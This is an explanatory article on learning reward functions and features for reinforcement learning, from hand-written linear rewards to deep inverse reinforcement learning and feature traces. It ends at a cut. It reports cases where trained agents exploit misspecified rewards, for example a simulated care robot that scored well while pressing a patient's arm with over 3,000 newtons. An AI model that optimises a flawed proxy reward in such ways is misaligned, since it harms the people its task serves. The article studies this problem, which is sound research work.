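# Learned reward features: neural networks in place of hand-specified features, and the risks of misspecified or opaque rewards

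## Reward functions, features and learning from people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward, which stands in for what people want from the agent. For a long time, engineers wrote the rule that computes the reward and chose its features, the measurable quantities it depends on, such as speed, distance to an obstacle or force on an object. Many robotics projects still work this way. Other robotics projects, and developers of chat assistants, train a neural network to learn both the rule and the features from examples of human behaviour or judgement. The network can learn features that an engineer would have forgotten or could not have put into a formula. It can also learn the wrong ones, and this is a risk because nobody has a list of the features it uses to check for mistakes.

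Roy (2024) notes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most researchers test their algorithms on benchmarks with a predefined reward. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning to a real task has to choose the reward, and Roy considers that choice a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

### States, actions and returns

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reduces goal-directed learning to three signals that pass between an agent and its surroundings: the state, which is the information the agent uses to choose an action; the action it chooses; and the reward, a single number that arrives one step later. For a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down, the state might be the angles and velocities of the joints, the actions might be motor voltages, and the reward might be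 +1 for each object in its place, with a small deduction at every step for jerky motion.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it fixes how probable each action is. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode,

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where T is the last step. Designers often multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ (the discount factor) a little below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which means that it will accept a bad reward now for better ones later. People who design rewards often forget this, as an experiment described below found.

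A reward function computes the reward from the state, and sometimes from the action too. The true reward is the one that captures what the people concerned want. Researchers know it in test environments because they wrote it, but in practice nobody has it written down, so every reward function in use is a proxy for it.

### Features and the linear reward

A reward feature is a quantity, computed from the state, on which the reward depends. If a designer wrote its formula, it is a hand-specified feature; if a neural network computes it with weights fitted to data, it is a learned feature. The simplest way to turn features into a reward is to multiply each by a weight and add up the results:

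r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. Suppose a delivery robot crosses a park, square by square. Let φ₁ be 1 on a dirt square and 0 elsewhere, and φ₂ be 1 on a grass square and 0 elsewhere, with weights of −1 and −3. A straight route over four grass squares has a return of 4 × (−3) = −12. A detour over eight dirt squares has a return of 8 × (−1) = −8, so the best policy takes the detour. If the weight on grass were −1.5, the straight route would have a return of −6 and the robot would take it. The weights determine how much each feature counts, but the reward can depend only on features that were included.

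Real rewards of this kind are similar. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular simulated walking task whose designers combined bonuses for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort.

### Demonstrations and preferences

Choosing the weights by hand means guessing how many metres of dirt path are worth one metre of spoiled lawn. The alternative is to infer the weights from people, mostly using two kinds of data.

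A demonstration is a record of somebody doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from such records and looks for a reward function that would explain them. People do not behave perfectly, so the explanation has to leave room for noise. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the model that most later work builds on. A trajectory ζ is a sequence of states and actions. Where actions have certain outcomes, its probability is

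P(ζ) = exp(R(ζ)) / Z,

where R(ζ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. The name comes from the principle behind the formula: among all the distributions that match the average feature counts in the demonstrations, it is the one that commits itself to nothing further.

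In the park, the model makes the detour exp(−8 + 12) = exp(4), or about 55, times as probable as the straight route. If the weight on grass were −2, both routes would have a return of −8 and people should take them equally often. So if people nearly always walk round the lawn, that is evidence for a heavy penalty on grass. To find the weights, the fitting procedure compares how much of each feature appears in the demonstrations with how much the current weights predict. It raises the weight of any feature that appears more than predicted, lowers the weight of any that appears less, and repeats until the two amounts match for every feature.

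A preference is a judgement between two things the agent did: two clips of a robot, or two answers to the same question. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model for such comparisons in 1952, long before anyone trained an agent with it. The probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. A reward model is a network that outputs a reward, usually after training on many such choices. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, so in the example it is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chose A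 and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if the person chose B. Training on each new choice moves the two rewards in the direction that reduces the penalty.

When only two trajectories are possible, the maximum-entropy formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. Both models assume that human error is random and more frequent when the options are nearly equally good. They therefore treat a mistake that people make consistently as a preference.

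### Why write features by hand

Hand-specified features can leave few weights to learn, and each weight can be easy to interpret. Ziebart and colleagues' work with taxi data shows both advantages. They followed 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh for twelve weeks, over more than 100,000 miles, and divided the record into about 13,000 trips. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, but they described each route by just 22 numbers, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of left, right and hard turns, and learned one weight for each.

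One advantage of hand-specified features is that the model has few numbers to estimate, so it can learn from little data. Ziebart and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the usable trips and tested on the rest. On average, the most likely route under their model shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give the example of a robot carrying a cup past a laptop. If distance from the laptop is already one of the robot's features, a single demonstration can be enough to teach it to keep the cup away from the laptop. Without that feature, the same demonstration could equally mean that the person wants the cup kept upright or likes curved paths.

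The other advantage is that people can read the result. Ziebart and colleagues converted the taxi weights into seconds of driving time for each type of turn and each mile of local road. Every new road segment on a route, for instance, adds a fixed 1.4 seconds. A driver could read a table of these values and object to an entry.

### What the list leaves out

Bobu and colleagues say that listing everything that matters is impossible for most real-world tasks. They add that even a feature a designer has thought of may take long trial and error to put into a formula.

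*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known illustration. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to find its way to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to tell them apart and writes a reward that favours quick progress and avoids grass where possible. Then the robot encounters lava. The perception system was not trained on anything like it and outputs a meaningless classification, the reward takes an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight in. Alice would have penalised lava heavily if she had thought of it. Her tests could not have revealed the omission, because rewards with and without a lava penalty produce the same behaviour wherever there is no lava.

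The park arithmetic shows how bad a plain omission can be. A lava square is neither dirt nor grass, so both features are 0 and so is the reward. A route over four lava squares has a return of 0, which beats the detour at −8 and the lawn at −12. Better weights would not help, since any weight times 0 is still 0. A cleverer rule for combining the two features could penalise every square that is neither dirt nor grass, but it would penalise a harmless paved square just as heavily, because both features are 0 on paving too. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues respond with a method, inverse reward design, that treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the situations she had in mind.)

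The lava example may seem contrived, and a competent engineer might anticipate the problem. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested people trained in reinforcement learning on a task where nothing was hidden. An agent moves about a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step thirst returns with a probability of 10%. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct choice is a reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise, and every learning algorithm available to the participants could learn from it.

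Thirty people took part, 17 of them doctoral students, and each had an hour. More than half (53%) handed in a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Nearly all had added rewards or penalties beyond the measure of success. One participant ranked the agent's possible states from best to worst and gave each a reward: 1.0 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1.0 for both. The best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat, even though each number looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water collects 0.3 at every step, some 60 points over the episode, while a trip to the food risks a spell of thirst at −1.0 a step.

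Booth and colleagues trace most of the faulty rewards to this habit of ranking states by how good they seem. Of the participants, 83% ranked states this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Some participants also tuned their rewards to one particular training set-up. Among the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had dropped a reward that did markedly better with at least one standard algorithm.

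This is one toy task, an hour is short, and seven of the thirty participants were undergraduates, so the 53% can't be used to estimate how often professional rewards fail. But real tasks involve far more than four numbers, and their designers have no exact measure of success to check against. Professionals also seem to work in much the same way. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of self-driving research, where all eight publications whose authors described their process had used a linear reward and adjusted its weights or features by hand until the car drove acceptably.

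Language models now write some reward functions, but the form of the reward has hardly changed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, an algorithm trains a policy on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. Most of the rewards were still weighted sums, and later rounds mostly adjusted the coefficients. The benchmarks' own rewards, which serve as the measure of success, were also flawed. In two simulated tasks, walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies scored above 75% of the reference reward, but the only two raters, who also co-wrote the paper, found all nine unnatural. Two simple scripts, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, scored about as well, so the problem is in the reward rather than the training. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's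 itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. That force was measured, so this result doesn't depend on the raters' judgment.

### What a network can learn

A neural network can replace some or all of the designer's work. It may learn only how to weigh and combine features that a designer has supplied. This keeps the inputs readable, but the lava problem remains, since two states with the same feature values must get the same reward. Alternatively, it may learn the features themselves from data that people provide for that purpose. Bobu and colleagues, for example, have a person guide a robot's arm away from the laptop several times to teach it what distance from the laptop is, and only then collect demonstrations of the task. Or the network may learn the features and the reward together from raw joint positions,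 camera images or text. Its inner layers then serve as features, though nobody chose or named them. The maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry formulas apply without change, because they require only a number for each trajectory or response, however it is computed.

Learning the features and reward together removes the need for a hand-written list of features, but it does not guarantee the right reward. A reward is misspecified if it differs from the true reward in ways that change which behaviour is best. Leaving out lava is therefore a misspecification, while doubling both weights in the park is harmless because it changes every return but not the robot's choice of route. A reward can be misspecified whether an engineer wrote it or a network learned it. Alice's robot combined a hand-written reward rule with a terrain classifier fitted to data, and both failed on lava. A fully learned reward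 can go wrong less visibly. It may predict people's judgements well on examples kept back from training and still lead to poor behaviour once an agent optimises it, a problem researchers call reward misidentification.

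## Learning features and reward together from demonstrations

Before researchers used deep networks to write features, they automated part of the work with simpler methods. A person supplied simple features, and an algorithm combined them into more complicated ones.

### Feature construction before deep networks

A regression tree sorts states by a series of yes-or-no tests on their features and gives each resulting group one value. In 2007 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues trained trees to tell an expert's path from other paths, and used the trees as new features. This method handled irrelevant inputs poorly. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun tested it on a simulated highway with many irrelevant inputs. It mispredicted the expert driver's action 27.2% of the time, no better than a plain weighted sum (27.0%). Their own algorithm, which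 builds logical conjunctions of the supplied features, such as "driving fast and close to a police car", had an error rate of 22.9%. Bobu and colleagues point out that this algorithm doesn't work in continuous state spaces and that the reward has to be one that conjunctions can express.

People can read a conjunction of simple features. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) tested a more flexible version on Objectworld, a simulated grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive close to both colour 1 and colour 2, negative close to colour 1 only, and zero elsewhere. The algorithm found four features. Two match this rule exactly, and the other two include colour 3, which doesn't affect the reward. Anyone who knows the task can spot that mistake in the printed list. But the method assumes that an expert has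 already supplied every relevant simple feature.

Gaussian processes allow rewards of almost any shape. Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), assumed that states with similar features have similar rewards, and learned from the demonstrations how much each feature counts towards similarity. The standard form of the method favours rewards that change smoothly, and its computing time grows with the cube of the number of reference states. The method still relies on supplied features, so, like a weighted sum, it could not have found Alice's lava.

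### Maximum-entropy deep IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept Ziebart and colleagues' model of the demonstrator and replaced the weighted sum with a neural network. Training repeats four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** The network, with its present weights θ, computes a reward r(s) for every state on the map.
2. **Solving for the policy.** The algorithm works out how a slightly noisy expert would act under those rewards. It gives each action the value Q(s,a) = r(s) + the expected value of the next state, and each state the value V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), which is a softened maximum over the actions. It repeats this until the values settle. The probability of an action is then exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).
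3. **Expected visits.** Starting where the demonstrations start, the algorithm spreads probability over the map step by step, using the policy and the known effects of each action. The total for a state, E[μ(s)], is how often the model expects the expert to pass through it.
4. **Gradient.** The algorithm compares these totals with μ_D(s), how often the demonstrators really visited each state, and changes the weights in the direction

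∂L/∂θ = Σₛ (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

Here L is the logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under the model. The bracket is positive for states that people visited more than the model predicts, so the rewards of those states should go up. The factor ∂r(s)/∂θ measures how much each weight affects the reward of state s. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes this factor by working backwards from the output through the layers.

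Suppose the current reward in the park is −1 for a dirt square and −2 for a grass square, so the model predicts that people take each route half the time. If they actually take the detour in nine walks out of ten, the difference is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 on each dirt square and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on each grass square. Training therefore raises the reward of dirt and lowers that of grass.

The older linear method is a special case. If r(s) = w·φ(s), then ∂r(s)/∂w is φ(s), and the gradient is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals expected under the model. With one feature for dirt and one for grass, eight dirt squares and four grass squares give a gradient of 8 × 0.4 = +3.2 for the dirt weight and 4 × (−0.4) = −1.6 for the grass weight. Ziebart and colleagues used this same correction to fit the taxi drivers' preferences. Their reward is equivalent to a network with a single linear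 output connected to every input and no constant term. Adding hidden layers doesn't change the first three steps. In the fourth, the differences of +0.4 and −0.4 also change the weights inside the network, and therefore the features.

*Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Budhraja and Oates, 2016) fits such a network with a genetic algorithm instead of backpropagation. The algorithm keeps and varies the networks whose policies best match the demonstrations. It adjusts the network's structure as well as its weights, but takes longer to run.

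### A reward that no weighted sum can express

To show what the hidden layers add, Wulfmeier and colleagues built a test called Binaryworld. Every cell of a grid is randomly blue or red. The input for a cell is nine numbers giving the colours of the cell and its eight neighbours, with 1 for blue and 0 for red. The true reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise.

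No weighted sum of the nine numbers can reproduce this. Take any weights w₁ to w₉, plus a constant b, and average the resulting reward over all patterns with n blue cells. Each cell is blue in n/9 of those patterns, so the average is

b + n · (w₁ + … + w₉)/9.

This average changes linearly as n grows. The true reward rises from three blue cells to four and falls from four to five, so a straight line cannot fit it.

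A network with one hidden layer can. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The number of blue cells, n, is itself a weighted sum in which every weight is 1, so four units are enough:

r = max(0, n−3) − 3·max(0, n−4) + 3·max(0, n−5) − max(0, n−6).

This gives 1 for n = 4, 2 − 3 = −1 for n = 5, 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 for n = 6, and 0 for every other n. Each unit computes how far the number of blue cells exceeds some threshold, a feature that was not on the input list. The formula proves only that suitable weights exist, and a trained network may learn quite different ones.

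Wulfmeier and colleagues' two-hidden-layer network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. The Gaussian process was accurate for some of the patterns in the demonstrations but not for patterns absent from them. The assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards fails here, because turning a single red cell blue can change the reward from positive to negative. Conjunctions can express the rule only by listing patterns one at a time, and Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number required at 2⁹, or 512.

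Binaryworld was designed to expose these weaknesses, so the result does not show how often rewards in real tasks have this shape.

### Noise, distractors and raw input

On Objectworld, which Levine and colleagues had introduced for the Gaussian-process method, the Gaussian process did well with few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The linear method again failed to capture the reward. The grid had 32 × 32 cells, and the inputs gave the distance to the nearest object of each colour. Wulfmeier and colleagues scored each method by its regret, the true reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, on both the training map and new random maps.

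The demonstrations in both tests came from a simulated expert that followed the best policy but took a random action 30% of the time. The network can therefore learn from an imperfect expert, but random mistakes are easier to handle because they average out over many demonstrations. Neither test used an expert that makes the same mistake every time, which the maximum-entropy model would treat as a preference.

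Wulfmeier and colleagues also added colours that had no effect on the reward. Both methods still worked, but the network overfitted slightly more, meaning it fitted chance patterns in the training data that do not hold elsewhere. They attribute this to the network's capacity, because a network flexible enough to discover a useful combination of inputs can also fit the noise in useless inputs. They left the figures out for lack of space, so it isn't clear how large the effect was.

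In all these runs the network started from prepared inputs. Another version started from the raw map, which recorded only which object or colour was in each cell. It had five layers, and the first two used 3 × 3 filters, small windows of weights that slide over the map and combine each cell with its neighbours. The network had to use these to learn its own substitutes for features such as "distance to the nearest object of colour 1" or "number of blue neighbours". With enough demonstrations, its regret approached that of the version with prepared features, but it needed more demonstrations because it had more weights to fit. It could not have done better than the prepared features, since the researchers had computed the true reward from them.

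Wulfmeier and colleagues expected the need for extra data to matter little in robotics, because robots can collect data themselves. That's doubtful for demonstrations, which usually take a person's time.

### Guided cost learning

Maximum-entropy deep IRL requires a model of what every action does in every state, and it recomputes the policy for the whole map after each update. This is manageable on a grid of 1,024 cells. It is harder for a robot arm that pours almonds, because the arm moves through a continuous range of positions and nobody has an exact model of how the almonds will fall.

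Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with trials on the robot. (They learn a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.) The quantity that is hard to compute is Z, the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. They estimate it from M trajectories that the robot has tried:

Z ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(ζⱼ)) / q(ζⱼ),

where q(ζ) is the probability that the robot's policy produces the trajectory ζ. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the robot tries some trajectories more often than others. Suppose that a robot in the park, with returns of −8 and −12 for the two routes, takes the detour in nine trials out of ten. On average the estimate is 0.9 × exp(−8)/0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−12)/0.1 = exp(−8) + exp(−12), which is exactly Z. Nobody had to know the effects of the robot's actions to get this number.

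The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off when the sample is small, because good trajectories contribute nearly all of Z and a robot that moves at random almost never produces one. Finn and colleagues therefore alternate between updating the reward and improving the policy. The robot runs a few trials with its current policy, and the algorithm uses them to update the reward network, raising the reward of the demonstrations relative to the robot's own attempts. The algorithm then fits simple local models of the robot's motion to the same trials and uses these models to improve the policy a little under the new reward, so that the next trials include better trajectories. Adversarial IRL uses a similar loop.

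The researchers tested this on a PR2, a two-armed robot, after guiding its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. One task was to place a plate gently in a slot of a dish rack, and the other was to pour almonds into a cup. A cost they had written by hand for the dish rack task made the robot so forceful that it cracked a plate. The table gives success rates. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates Z from samples but does not improve the policy that produces them.

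| Task and form of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning: policy learned along with the reward | Guided cost learning: new policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, quadratic formula | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The hidden layers also mattered on a physical robot. The quadratic formula had the same inputs as the network and was more flexible than a weighted sum of them, but it never succeeded at pouring.

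The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time when the researchers reran the whole procedure for each new position of the cup, so that the reward and policy adapted to it together. When they kept the finished reward and trained a fresh policy on it for a new position, the success rate fell to 34%. They conclude that in complex tasks the learned reward tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. That is a reasonable way to teach a robot a skill, but it is little help to anyone who wants a reward that specifies the goal of the task.

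Finn and colleagues also had to put back some of the structure that hand-specified features used to provide. Their networks for the simulated tasks had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and a few dozen demonstrations cannot pin down so many. They added two penalties. One applies when the reward changes unevenly over time:

[(r_{t+1} − r_t) − (r_t − r_{t−1})]².

The other discourages rewards that fall as a demonstration proceeds, on the assumption that an expert makes steady progress towards the goal. The designers admit that this doesn't always hold. Although they no longer wrote the features by hand, they still specified what a plausible reward looks like.

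For the pouring task, the researchers learned the visual features separately from the reward. They first trained a network to compress camera images into a few points, then gave these points to the reward network along with the position and speed of the gripper. They also tried to learn the reward directly from pixels but failed, because too many different rewards fitted the data. One reviewer for ICML, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected to calling a network with two hidden layers "deep" and asked for evidence that the method would work with larger networks.

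### Images and text in recent work

Learning from pixels has since become possible, at least in video games. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) reports good results on two Atari games and describes its method as the first Bayesian IRL to train on raw pixels. A Bayesian method infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, so it also shows how uncertain the reward remains after the demonstrations. To do this, the paper's method mainly learns a distribution over action values, the Q(s,a) of the maximum-entropy calculation.

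Robotics researchers often start from visual features learned beforehand by a neural network. The network converts a camera image into a list of numbers, and the reward rises as the list for the current image gets closer to the list for an image of the goal. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this works for short skills but can fail on long tasks, where progress depends on doing things in the right order. For example, if a robot has to open a drawer, put a cup inside and close it, the starting scene looks much like the finished one. The paper splits the task into stages and rewards each separately.

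Another approach changes the reward network's input. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a method that turns video into a graph of objects and their interactions and builds the reward from the graph, because raw pixels contain too much distracting detail. The reward then depends again on a designer's judgement that objects and their interactions are what matter. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) has the related aim of learning invariant rewards for real robots from a few demonstrations.

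Some recent models score task progress directly from video instead of trying to explain the demonstrator's behavior, an approach that *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) contrasts with IRL. Such a model can give a high score to a robot that does the task differently from the demonstrator.

For text, a demonstration is an answer that somebody wrote, and each action adds a word. The effect of each action is therefore known exactly, but there are too many possible answers to sum over, so Z still has to come from samples or some other approximation. Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) cites a review of IRL in post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Reward models for text more often learn from preferences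 than from demonstrations.

### The argument for end-to-end learning

End-to-end learning means training everything between the raw input and the reward at once, without choosing features in between. The case for it rests on three premises:

1. Designers do not know all the features on which the true reward depends, or cannot write formulas for them.
2. A neural network can represent those features.
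3. The available data can select them from everything else that the network could represent.

If all three hold, a network trained on raw input will arrive at the right reward, and nobody has to list its features.

The experiments most strongly support the claim that networks can represent the features. In Binaryworld, a small network learned a reward that no weighted sum can express, and the PR2 robot could pour almonds only with the network version of the reward.

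These experiments hardly test whether designers lack the right features, because the researchers wrote the rules for Binaryworld and Objectworld themselves. The evidence that designers lack them comes from cases like the cracked plate and the faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues collected. Even if designers do lack the right features, they don't necessarily need a deep network. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use polynomials of the state variables as candidate features and let an algorithm choose among them. Their method recovered rewards that captured the expert's policy in several simulated control tasks, and each feature has a formula that people can read. It suits states made up of angles and speeds, but with a camera image it would have to start from products of pixel brightnesses, which mean very little.

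The claim that data can select the features is the weak point. In its favour, the network that started from the bare map came close to the prepared features when it had enough demonstrations, and the reward for placing plates worked at new positions. But those maps were small, and the simulated expert was following the reward the network had to find, apart from random slips. On the robot, with about 30 human demonstrations, the pouring reward transferred poorly to new cup positions, and learning from pixels failed altogether. The network's flexibility makes selection harder because each additional function it can represent is another candidate to rule out using the demonstrations. Some candidates would remain even with unlimited demonstrations, because different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes. Bajgar and colleagues' Atari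 results show that pixels are no longer a barrier in principle. Still, much of the recent robotics work uses pretrained visual features or a ready-made description of objects, which leaves less to learn from the demonstrations than in full end-to-end learning.

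## Teaching or selecting features separately from the reward

A demonstration has to teach a network two things at once: which features matter, and how much each of them is worth. When a person steers the robot's cup of coffee around the laptop, the network has to work out from that path both that the laptop matters and how long a detour it justifies. Bobu and Peng, in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argue that people give demonstrations to show how to do a task, so the data teach what matters in it only indirectly. They want robots to ask for data about the features first, and to use demonstrations or corrections afterwards to learn how the features combine. (Developers who score a chatbot's answers against written criteria divide the work in a similar way.)

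### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced a type of data for the first stage, called a feature trace. To teach closeness to the laptop, a person holds the robot's arm, places the cup directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it away until the distance seems safe. The robot records the states along the way. The person only has to move the arm so that closeness keeps falling, and doesn't have to rate closeness with a number, which people do unreliably.

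Every earlier state in a trace should therefore have a higher feature value than every later one. A trace of 11 states gives 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 ordered pairs, and a trace of 31 states gives 465. A neural network takes in a state and outputs a feature value. Training fits the network to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to the feature values of two states instead of the rewards of two options.

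Ordered pairs alone would allow the network to assign values that fall from 5 to 3 along one trace and from 2 to 0 along another. Training therefore also uses pairs of starting states and pairs of end states, and penalises the network for ranking one state in a pair above the other. Ten traces give only 45 pairs of each kind, against several thousand ordered pairs, so the researchers multiplied the penalty for the start and end pairs by ten.

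A trace is less informative than its number of pairs suggests. If the person lowers the arm while moving it away from the laptop, all 55 pairs fit "height above the table" as well as they fit "closeness to the laptop". Separating the two features takes more traces that start at other heights and leave in other directions. Still, traces provide data that demonstrations mostly lack, because every trace starts with the cup over the laptop, where a good demonstration never takes it.

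Once the features are ready, the robot treats the reward as a weighted sum of them and learns the weights from a few demonstrations, using the maximum-entropy method. Three features need only three such weights, but each feature is itself a network. In the experiments, each of these networks had 27 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 6,000 weights. Three of them together have nearly as many weights as the baseline, a single network with about 20,000, so any advantage has to come mainly from the data.

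### How the robot notices a missing feature

Bobu and colleagues also cover the case where the robot already knows some features and is at work when a person pushes its arm to correct it. The robot has to decide whether the push concerns a feature it knows. It computes a confidence

β ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a\*‖²),

where ‖a‖ is the strength of the push and ‖a\*‖ is the strength of the most economical push that would have changed the known features in the same way.

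Suppose the robot's only features are the height of the cup and its tilt. A person pushes the arm down with a strength of 5, and the smallest push that would lower it that far has a strength of 4.8. The difference between the squares is 25 − 23.04 = 1.96, so the confidence is 1/1.96 = 0.51 (taking the constant of proportionality as 1). The person then pushes the arm sideways, away from the laptop, with the same strength. This changes neither height nor tilt, so the smallest push with the same effect on them has a strength of 0, and the confidence drops to 1/25 = 0.04. That is below the threshold of 0.1 set by Bobu and colleagues, so the robot pauses and asks for feature traces. It then adds the new feature with a weight of 0 and uses the sideways push to update the weight. Because that push reduced closeness to the laptop along the path, the robot learns to avoid being close to it.

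Bobu and Peng describe three ways this can go wrong. First, a clumsy push looks much like a missing feature. Second, a feature that the robot knows but has learned badly can also lower its confidence, in which case it needs more traces for the old feature. The third error is harder to catch because the known features provide a wrong explanation for the push. If the person pushes the cup down as well as away from the laptop, the robot may conclude that they want it lower and never ask. Bobu and Peng expect this especially when the robot's features can express a great deal, since some combination of them will then fit almost any single push.

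### Results with expert teachers

In the experiments with expert teachers, someone who knew how the algorithm worked taught six features using a seven-jointed robot arm, recording 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the two hardest. The researchers compared each learned feature with its exact formula at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many far from any trace. For the laptop feature, the formula was 0.3 minus the horizontal distance from the laptop in metres, with a minimum of zero, so it penalised passing over the laptop at any height.

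Four traces were enough to learn the laptop and table features well. The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values in the space between them, and the network learned only its general shape. When the researchers cut the input from 27 numbers to the nine that mattered, the network learned the finer structure too. They had also trained on positions and orientations separately, because the network picked up spurious correlations when given both. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientations was right in about 85% of runs, and its wrong choices made the learned feature worse. People no longer wrote the feature's formula, but they still did some of the designer's work by choosing the inputs.

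To test the rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared the two-stage method with maximum-entropy deep IRL, which they trained on deliberately varied demonstrations. The table shows the largest amounts of data in each setting. In both settings the baseline had more recorded states to learn from.

| Setting | Data for two stages | Data for deep IRL | Expert-taught features | Novice-taught features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
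| One feature missing, two known | 10 traces, plus corrections | 10 demonstrations | Two stages closer to the true reward, with better paths | Two stages closer to the true reward |
| One to three features, all taught from scratch | 10 traces per feature, plus 1 to 3 demonstrations | 10 to 30 demonstrations | Two stages closer overall; paths better with two or three features | No significant difference |

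With three features, the two-stage method used roughly 1,100 recorded states and the baseline roughly 1,900. The difference in reward error was statistically significant in both settings (p < 0.0001), but the repeated runs drew on the same small pools of expert data. The runs show that the result doesn't depend on which traces the robot gets, but they are little evidence that it would hold with other teachers.

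The evidence on behaviour is weaker when the robot learns everything from scratch. Across all three tasks, the two methods' paths did not differ significantly in true reward. Bobu and colleagues then left out the one-feature task, which deep IRL also solved, and found a significant difference in the other two. A test chosen after seeing the first result is weaker evidence than one planned in advance. The true rewards were also exact weighted sums of the features, which is the form the two-stage method assumes.

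### Results with novices

Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. After a practice task, each gave ten traces per feature. Their features were far closer to the true ones than an untrained network's were, and the difference from the experts' features was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The researchers point out that this result doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts.

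When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' version of it still led to a better reward than deep IRL. When novices taught all the features, the advantage was no longer reliable, because each feature contained errors and the reward combined them. Bobu and colleagues suggest not reading too much into this negative result, since the baseline had expert demonstrations from the physical robot while the novices struggled with a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene. That's fair, but experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that taught the robot how to combine the novices' features, so the study never tested whether novices could teach both the features and how to combine them. Nearly all the participants were young men, and all had a technical background.

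### Judgements of similarity

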